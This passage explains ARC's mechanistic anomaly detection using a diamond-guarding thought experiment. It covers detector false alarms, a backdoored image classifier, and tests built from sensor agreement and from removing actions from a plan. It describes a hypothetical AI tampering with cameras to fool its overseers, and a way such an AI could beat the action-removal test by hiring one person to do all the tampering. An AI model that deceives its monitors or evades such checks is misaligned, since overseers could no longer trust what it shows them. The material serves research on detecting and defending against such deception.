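| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No | No |
| The lock defeats the thief | 9.87% | No | No |
| The thief faints | 0.08% | Yes | No |
| A screen hides the theft | 0.05% | Yes | No |

With the larger ε, the method catches the screen but also raises an alarm when a thief faints. With the smaller ε, the engineers have underestimated the tampering in their data, and the screen passes as normal. The result also depends on how the engineers divide up the reasons. Christiano gives the extreme example of a billion equally important reasons why objects stay put, each as rare as tampering.

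Some contamination may be tolerable in practice. Keenan and colleagues tested an image classifier with a backdoor and added images containing the backdoor's trigger to the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC of their simplest detector fell from 0.98 to 0.93. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

Avoiding false alarms about harmless novelty is harder. If nobody tried to steal the diamond while the engineers were collecting trusted data, a new defence will be an abnormal reason for it to be safe. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm, so that the diamond falls back into place. He doubts that any definition would count this as the usual reason and still flag tampering. He expected false alarms even when a robber brought an unfamiliar drill, while others at ARC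 expected them only in stranger cases. But he wasn't sure they really disagreed, since nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could disagree about.

In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader called Vaniver argued that in the important cases we typically want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. Experiments also suggest that detectors respond to novelty in general. Keenan and colleagues count it as a success that their method separates photographs of house numbers from the animals and vehicles that the classifier was trained on, even though the house numbers are harmless.

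Christiano replies that an AI could still protect the diamond in ways that no human understands, as long as the camera image still comes from the diamond in the usual way. In other applications, people could examine the flagged cases more closely. He also suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted data, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond. A new defence changes why the diamond is there but not why the sensors agree, so it would not set off the alarm. The alarm would go off if a thief fooled each sensor separately, because their agreement would then have a new cause. Christiano thought this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but ARC mostly set it aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

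ARC later considered a related test that removes some of the AI's actions from a plan and checks whether the camera footage would still be consistent. If half of the actions were removed from an honest plan to defend the diamond, the diamond might be lost, but every camera would show that it was gone. Half of a plan to tamper with the cameras might leave one showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Matolcsi calls the test clever but points out that the AI could hire somebody to do all the tampering. Removing that one action would then leave the footage consistent. The test can also flag an honest AI. If a robber is trying to tamper with every camera and the AI is defending them all, removing half of its actions exposes half of the cameras and makes the footage inconsistent. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that this is a weakness and has no solution yet.

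An alarm also doesn't indicate what is wrong. This hardly matters on a quiet night, because the owner can reject the flagged plan and choose another. But if she relies on the AI for something important, turning it off could be catastrophic, as awestover points out in *MAD Agenda*. On the night when a professional gang attacks, every plan that would save the diamond may be new to the detector. Those plans would set off the same alarm as a theft, so she would have to work out for herself which of the flagged plans were thefts.
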